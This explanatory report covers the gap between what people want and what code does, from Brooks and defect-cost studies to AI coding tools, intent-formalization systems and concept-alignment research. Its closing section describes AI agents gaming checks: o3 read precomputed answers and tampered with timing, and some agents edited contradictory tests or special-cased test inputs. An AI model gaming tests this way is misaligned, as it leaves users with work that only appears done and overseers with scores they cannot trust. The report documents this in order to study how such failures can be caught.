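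Brooks answered in 1995 that the 1952 comparison failed because accidental work dominated programming then. His claim had been that too little of it remained for its removal to bring such huge gains again. He was more sympathetic to Harel's modelling tools, since he had himself recommended quick prototypes to find out what customers want.

Brooks's and Harel's papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Neither measured how much of the work was essential, although Brooks's prediction depends on that proportion. Harel's simulated lift would also contain its designer's mistakes about the world, such as assuming that the brake never wears.

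### Whether late fixes cost a hundred times more

Brooks claimed that wrong requirements are very hard to correct later. In a popular numerical version of this claim, a mistake costs up to 100 times more to fix if found late. The idea is plausible because changing one sentence in the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, along with tests and manuals.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation of this claim back to Boehm's 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, and related work. The book used data from IBM, TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs on large systems of the 1970s. Boehm found a much flatter curve for small projects. One later paper listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used data from real projects. Four of the others were made-up examples.

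Menzies and his colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their time by the minute, along with when each mistake entered the project and when somebody removed it. For mistakes in the requirements, the figures were:

| When developers fixed the mistake | Median minutes | Minutes for the slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 or more |
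| Design inspection | 9 | 38 or more |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 or more |
| Testing of single parts | 10 | 40 or more |
| Testing of parts together | 33 | 95 or more |
| Testing of the whole system | 24 | 126 or more |

The largest increase in the table is threefold, whereas a hundredfold increase would have turned 13 minutes into more than 21 hours. The researchers' statistical tests found no significant difference between these stages, though the times vary so much that the tests could easily have missed a real doubling. But the table shows nothing like the rise in Boehm's curve for large projects, which reaches about a hundredfold before delivery.

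The study has some large gaps, which its researchers acknowledge. The data stops before delivery, after which fixes may take much more work. Engineers from IBM and Toshiba had reported ratios of 117 and 137 for large projects after delivery, though without publishing the data. Most of the 171 projects were small, with a median of six people working for two months. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews that came from the employer of two of the researchers. Teams with worse habits, or larger programs, might still see a steep rise.

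The time spent fixing a mistake is also only part of its cost. A programmer could have corrected the Mars Climate Orbiter's units in minutes, either before launch or nine months later, but by the later date the spacecraft had been lost. A time log would show almost no extra work from correcting such a mistake late.

### National estimates of the damage

*The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002) estimated that faulty software cost the US economy $59.5 billion a year, or about 0.6% of output. Users bore $38.3 billion of this, for example by working around errors and redoing lost work, and developers bore the rest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) commissioned the study from the research institute RTI. Researchers surveyed software developers and users in financial services and in car and aircraft manufacturing, estimated the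 costs there, and scaled the result up to the whole economy.

The researchers thought better testing could feasibly save $22.2 billion, which would leave most of the cost in place. Their total may also be wrong because they scaled it up from two industries, and hospitals, shops and government offices may lose more or less per employee than carmakers and banks do. NIST develops standards and methods for testing, so it had some interest in showing that the lack of them was expensive.

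Herb Krasner's *The Cost of Poor Software Quality in the US* (2022) puts the cost much higher, at $2.41 trillion or more, around 9% of US output. It separately estimates *technical debt*, the work companies will have to do later because they left known problems in their software, at about $1.52 trillion. Krasner wrote the report for the Consortium for Information & Software Quality (CISQ), an industry group. Synopsys, which sold tools for finding faults in code, sponsored it.

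Krasner assembled his total largely from other organisations' published estimates instead of surveying companies. It includes losses from cybercrime that exploits weaknesses in software. An attacker may get in through a programmer's mistake, but the loss also depends on the attacker, the victim's precautions and the price of what was stolen. The total is about ten times what all American software developers earn in a year. It could be right, because a small mistake can do a lot of damage, but confirming it would take much better data.

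The cost of a single failure is easier to check. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures companies against such outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike traced the crash to one part of its software expecting 21 values when another supplied 20, an error that clearer goals from customers such as airlines and hospitals would not have prevented.

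### How much of this is translation

The national estimates can't be used to work out what the work costs in labour, because they combine the costs of misread requirements, miscounted lists and burglaries. The figures for working time are more useful, but they still give a wide range.

A broad count of the work of turning goals into code includes requirements, design and implementation, which make up 57% of the effort in COCOMO II's default plan. Assessment takes up another 20%, partly to check the translation and partly to look for faults in the machinery. A narrow count includes only coding new features and designing systems, which took about 17% of the week at Microsoft. American developers earn $234 billion a year, so the broad count comes to about $130 billion a year and the narrow count to about $40 billion. The true figure might lie outside this range, since the 57% comes from a planning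 manual and the 17% from people's memories of a single week at a single company.

Meetings are the largest unknown because surveys don't separate those that involve translation, such as settling whether a child-support debt ends the interview, from those that don't, such as planning the holiday rota. Researchers could ask developers to label a sample of their half-hours by what they were trying to work out: what somebody wanted, how the world behaves, how to express a rule in code, or how to meet the computer's technical requirements. High-level languages have already removed much of the last kind of work. Brooks expected the lasting difficulty to be in the first two kinds, and nobody has recorded how much time they take.

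## When AI writes the code: what people still have to specify

In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The prospectus also reported that the average Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day from July to September as in 2024, according to Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

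People still direct and supervise AI's work. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. Anthropic says Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. The company described about 90% of the work as a collaboration, in which Claude can do "large chunks" under close direction.

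A programmer working this way would describe the oak-watering function in a paragraph, then read the code that the AI wrote. Most of the 27% of effort that COCOMO II assigns to implementation would disappear. But somebody would still have to decide what "young" means and check that the code used that meaning.

### More code than people can review

Early in 2025, AI tools seem to have slowed some programmers down. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, let experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had made them faster.

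METR (2026) then reported on a second trial, which began that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because 30% to 50% of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore lacked many of the tasks where AI helps most, and the true speedup was probably larger.

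Company records don't have this problem, though nobody assigned the tools at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The chief measured output in merged *pull requests*, which are packages of code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the main program. Output per person had nearly doubled by the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with use, though hardly at all in the company's oldest code.

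Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. Developers reverted merged changes no more often than before. The code may have been as good as ever, or people may have been reading it less closely and noticing fewer faults.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that coding agents (AI systems that carry out whole tasks semi-autonomously) raised the number of lines of code written by 30% and pull requests by 23% across 718 firms. Reviews took longer, and reviewers made more comments and sent more code back for revision. The firms did not complete significantly more tasks or projects, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

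*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same narrowing among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the estimated combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
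|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the work arriving from the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people to deal with it. If both inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification, a stage produces

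*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the incoming work, *H* is the human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If *A* doubles and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises to 1.21. Even with an unlimited supply of code, *Y* would never exceed 1.26, a limit much like the one Brooks described.

More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software either. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

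The data in these three studies stop in the spring of 2026, and models have improved since. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. They were trying to make a script run faster, so they could measure success by timing it, and nobody had to work out what the user wanted. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

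Such results are hard to combine into one number. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of AI coding assistants, and a typical study used five of them. Outsiders also can't easily check what happens inside the leading companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

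### Two ways to remove duplicates

The number of pull requests doesn't measure whether the code does what people wanted. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that the intent gap, the difference between what people want and what the code does, is now the main obstacle to reliable software. AI produces code faster than people can examine it, and its mistakes are harder to spot because the code usually looks right.

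His example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". A typical model writes a program that keeps one copy of each number, so 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. But the user may have wanted to drop every number that appears more than once, which would leave 1, 3, 4. The model's program runs without errors, so a user who wanted the second result might not notice the mistake.

Lahiri proposes that AI systems translate people's informal requests into specifications that a computer can check, which he calls *intent formalization*. He distinguishes four levels:

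| Specification | What it contains | How a computer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Particular inputs with the right outputs | Runs the program on those inputs |
| Code contracts | Conditions written in an ordinary programming language | Checks them whenever the program runs |
| Logical contracts | Conditions written in a language designed for proofs | Tries to prove that they hold for every input |
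| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a specialised notation | Generates the program from it |

The more demanding levels cost more, so a parks department might settle for a few tests where a bank would want a proof. At the most demanding level, a system called 3DGen has turned the prose standards for 20 network formats into specifications, from which a compiler produces provably correct code for reading messages. Someone still has to check that each specification matches the prose standard.

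Writing a condition that rules out the wrong reading is harder than it looks. Lahiri's condition for a user who wants to drop every repeated number amounts to this:

```python
once = [n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]
assert all(n in once for n in result)
assert all(n in result for n in once)
```

The first line collects the numbers that appear exactly once in the original list. The second requires every number in the result to be one of these, and the third requires the result to include all of them. They correctly reject 1, 2, 3, 4 but wrongly accept 1, 1, 3, 4, because the first line counts copies only in the original list. They also accept 4, 3, 1, which is a problem only if the user cares about the order.

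### Settling the reading with yes or no

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, asks the user about examples instead of formulas. It works roughly as follows:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary English.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and some tests.
3. TiCoder gives priority to tests on which the candidates produce different outputs.
4. The user marks a test as right, wrong or undefined.
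5. TiCoder discards candidates that conflict with the answer, ranks the others, and goes on to another test if necessary.

For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", TiCoder might first propose that 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 should give 2, 3. The user agrees. It then proposes that 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2, and the user says no. TiCoder therefore drops every program that keeps repeated elements, without the user having to think of the rule or read any code.

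In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged whether AI-written code was right 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% of the time without it. They also found the work less mentally demanding with TiCoder. Developers can rerun the approved tests whenever somebody changes the program. But the study was small, and its tasks were short, self-contained functions. Lahiri acknowledges that generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for larger programs, and that much real software does things a list of inputs and outputs can't easily capture.

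TiCoder could help with the oak-watering request. Suppose some candidate programs list a young oak that has no moisture reading and others leave it out. TiCoder could show such a tree to the parks department, which would decide whether it belongs on the list. The programmer in the earlier example made that decision without asking anyone.

But if every candidate also listed saplings still waiting to be planted, no test would tell them apart on that point, and TiCoder would not ask about it. Knight and Leveson's students failed on the same inputs because those parts of the problem were hard for everybody. Candidates from a single language model probably share even more mistakes. An employee who has driven out to water a tree that hadn't been planted yet could supply the missing test.

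### Checking the specification itself

Language models can also write conditions for code that already exists. On a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, conditions that models wrote from English descriptions caught one bug in eight, including some that an older automatic tool had missed. The models in that work were several generations behind those of late 2026.

If a model writes the specification, somebody has to find out whether it is any good. Lahiri suggests measuring two properties with the help of examples whose right answers people already know. A specification is *sound* on those examples if it accepts all the right outputs. To measure whether it is *complete*, researchers alter the outputs and calculate

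completeness = altered outputs rejected / all altered outputs

In one case, expert reviewers had rated a model's specification for the shared elements of two lists as "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3. Here is how the specification would treat four wrong ones:

| Wrong output | Original specification | Corrected specification |
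|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2, 2 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 5 | Rejects | Rejects |

The original rejects only half of these, because it never requires the shared elements to be in the result. An empty list therefore satisfies it, as one did the sorting specification. The experts missed this error, but an automated check of this kind found it, and the correction replaced "if" with "if and only if". The check still depends on the examples, so a specification could get a perfect score and still be wrong if the person who supplied them had misunderstood what the user wanted.

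Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, have the user check the specification instead. Their system, Astrogator, is built for Ansible, a language for setting up computers remotely. It translates the user's request into a formal notation close to English. Once the user confirms this specification, Astrogator tries to prove that the generated code matches it. On 21 tasks, it verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones.

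They describe the remaining gap with sets. Let *U* be the set of programs that would satisfy the user, and *P* the set of programs that meet the written specification. If the specification is true to the request but leaves things out, then

*U* ⊆ *P*

so every program the user would accept meets the specification, but a program may meet the specification without satisfying the user. The request "create a file at /some/path", for example, doesn't mention what the file should contain or who should own it. A proof puts the program in *P*. Only the user can tell whether it is also in *U*.

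Some of the mistakes Astrogator looks for would be hard to spot by reading the code. One task was to set a variable in a system file. Some generated programs searched for any line that began with the variable's name, so a program meant to change `key` could also overwrite `keys`.

### Asking, guessing and failing

A colleague who received a vague request would often ask what it meant. To test whether language models do the same, Jie Wu and Fatemeh Fard rewrote standard programming problems in *HumanEvalComm* (2025) to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. More than 60% of the responses contained code instead of a question. For most of the models, the share of problems solved fell by 35% to 52%.

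In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from real software problem reports and let coding agents question a simulated user who had the full report. The agents had trouble telling complete requests from incomplete ones, and by default they seldom asked anything. When they did ask, they got useful information, and their success rate on the incomplete requests rose by up to 74% in relative terms.

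Both experiments used older models, and newer ones may ask questions more often. The simulated user also had an answer to every question, whereas a parks department may never have decided how dry is too dry. An agent's question would at least show the department that it had a decision to make.

Agents could also ask too many questions. By Huamani's account, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August 2026. If each had asked one question a day, staff would have had about 30,000 to answer daily. An agent therefore needs some sense of which uncertainties are worth asking about. A wrong guess about missing sensors could kill trees, whereas one about the order of a list wastes a few minutes.

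### Dijkstra's objection to programming in English

In a short 1978 note, "On the foolishness of 'natural language programming'", Edsger Dijkstra attacked the idea that programming would become easier if people could do it in their native language. He accepted that this would shift work from the person to the machine, but doubted that it would make the person's life simpler.

He thought people were wrong to regard formal notation as a burden. Its strength is that a few simple rules determine what is legitimate, which excludes many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. In his view, Greek mathematics got stuck because the Greeks worked in words and pictures. Schoolchildren using modern symbols can now do what once took a genius.

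The usual reply is that a coding agent can interpret a sentence using the rest of the program, its tests and the documents around it. Dijkstra was thinking of machines that had no such context. If the parks department already uses 15% as its threshold for dry soil in another program, an agent can find and use that number. Lahiri makes the related point that when a user asks for a change to existing software, the old code and tests are part of what the user means.

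Context helps when the answer already exists somewhere, but not when nobody has made the decision. It can also suggest the wrong answer. For example, the 15% may have been chosen for birches in sandy soil. Dijkstra's argument was also partly about the effect on the writer. Meyer discovered that a text could have no lines only because he tried to write the definition as a formula. Someone who types a paragraph and gets a working program back never has to try that.

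TiCoder suggests a compromise that Dijkstra didn't consider. The user starts in English, and the machine produces a few small formal statements for the user to accept or reject. The user loses some of the discipline that comes from writing the formal text, but keeps its precision where the English can be read in more than one way.

### The first instruction

In 2020, Wentworth expected AI systems to eventually take over translating human goals into code, but he worried about how they would start. He compared the problem to teaching English to a Korean speaker who has no idea that there is a language to learn. Pointing at a tree and saying "tree" achieves little, because the Korean speaker doesn't know what the pointing is for.

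If the English speaker could get the phrase "please learn this language" across, the listener could learn the rest from examples. People would then have to translate only one instruction instead of everything. But they can't delegate that instruction to the AI system, because they haven't yet conveyed to it that they want anything translated. If they get the instruction wrong, everything that follows from it will be wrong too.

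A nearly correct version might not be enough. Wentworth imagines an English speaker using a dictionary that is 95% accurate to ask a Korean-speaking friend for help. Asking what the friend would say to get an idea across is a slightly different question from asking what the English speaker should say, though the answer is usually the same. But a local might win over a shopkeeper with a joke that would cause offence coming from a foreigner. Finding the dictionary's wrong entries takes another source of information about what the words mean, however cleverly the English speaker studies it. Shah suggested trying the words out.

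Language models have weakened this argument. Developers trained them to predict large amounts of human writing, which is full of people making requests, misunderstanding each other and explaining themselves. They then trained the models on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of the models' own answers. They never supplied a low-level definition of "do what the user means", and Wentworth had doubted that either examples or incentives would work. Yet a model trained this way can turn the request about the oaks into a program and explain what it took "young" to mean. In ordinary cases, developers seem to have succeeded in conveying the first instruction.

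His worry about near misses applies to the ratings. People rate answers highly when they look right, so training on ratings can teach a model to do what people mean, or to do what people will approve of. These lead to different behavior only when the rater can't tell a right answer from one that just looks right, and those cases are hard to find by rating more answers.

### How closely models' concepts match people's

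The reader mentioned earlier, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, expected AI systems to form concepts at many levels, as people do. Wentworth replied that these concepts would help only as far as they resembled human ones. Neither could test this in 2020, but researchers have since begun to.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues showed models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They used 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 objects, to work out which qualities the models relied on. They found 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, and the objects fell into groups much like those in human judgments.

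Language models match people less well on finer distinctions. Chen Shani and colleagues found in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) that models sort things into broadly the same categories as people but agree less about which members are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. In a 2025 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The ratings were close for abstract qualities, less close for sensory qualities, and least close for qualities connected with bodily movement. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on visual qualities.

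These results favour Byrnes on whether high-level concepts would form at all. They also support Wentworth's condition, because the resemblance is uneven. An AI system and a gardener would probably agree on which trees are oaks, but they might disagree about how far a leaf can droop before the tree needs water, which the gardener learned by handling leaves. The experiments also dealt mostly with single words and familiar objects, whereas people's instructions often depend on phrases like "undue hardship" that even courts interpret differently.

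These models' concepts may resemble human ones partly because the models learned from human writing. A system that learned mainly from sensor data, closer to the one in Wentworth's thought experiment, might form different concepts.

### Knowing what the user wants and doing it

A model can understand a request and still not carry it out as the user meant. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes clear examples. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. In one run, o3 searched the computer's memory for the right answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and returned that. It also interfered with how the software measured time. It received an excellent score without making the program any faster.

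METR caught o3 cheating in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 on another. METR suspected this was because o3 could read the scoring code in the first set. When asked whether this kind of behaviour was what the user had intended, o3 answered no all ten times, so a better explanation of the goal would have given it no new information.

Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured this more directly in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They gave agents programming tasks in which the tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by ignoring the instructions. On one set of tasks based on real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote programs that recognised the test inputs and treated them as special cases. On simpler tasks, telling the model to stop and report a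 faulty test reduced the cheating to almost nothing, so at least some of it depended on the wording of the instructions.

These rates vary so much between models and tasks that they can't be carried over to the models of late 2026. But what people should specify depends on the kind of failure. If a model has misunderstood "young", a definition or an example will help. If it understands the word but writes code just to pass the tests, each new test gives it another target. Lahiri's approved tests and Astrogator's confirmed queries are designed mainly to address misunderstanding, although wrong code is much less likely to pass a proof that covers every input than a handful of examples.

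A parks department could guard against both by keeping some of its evidence from the agent. A gardener could examine fifty young oaks, write down which ones need water, and compare the notes with the program's list. This would expose a program written to pass the visible tests, or one with the wrong threshold for clay. The check would take the gardener a day or two, and the agent couldn't do it instead.
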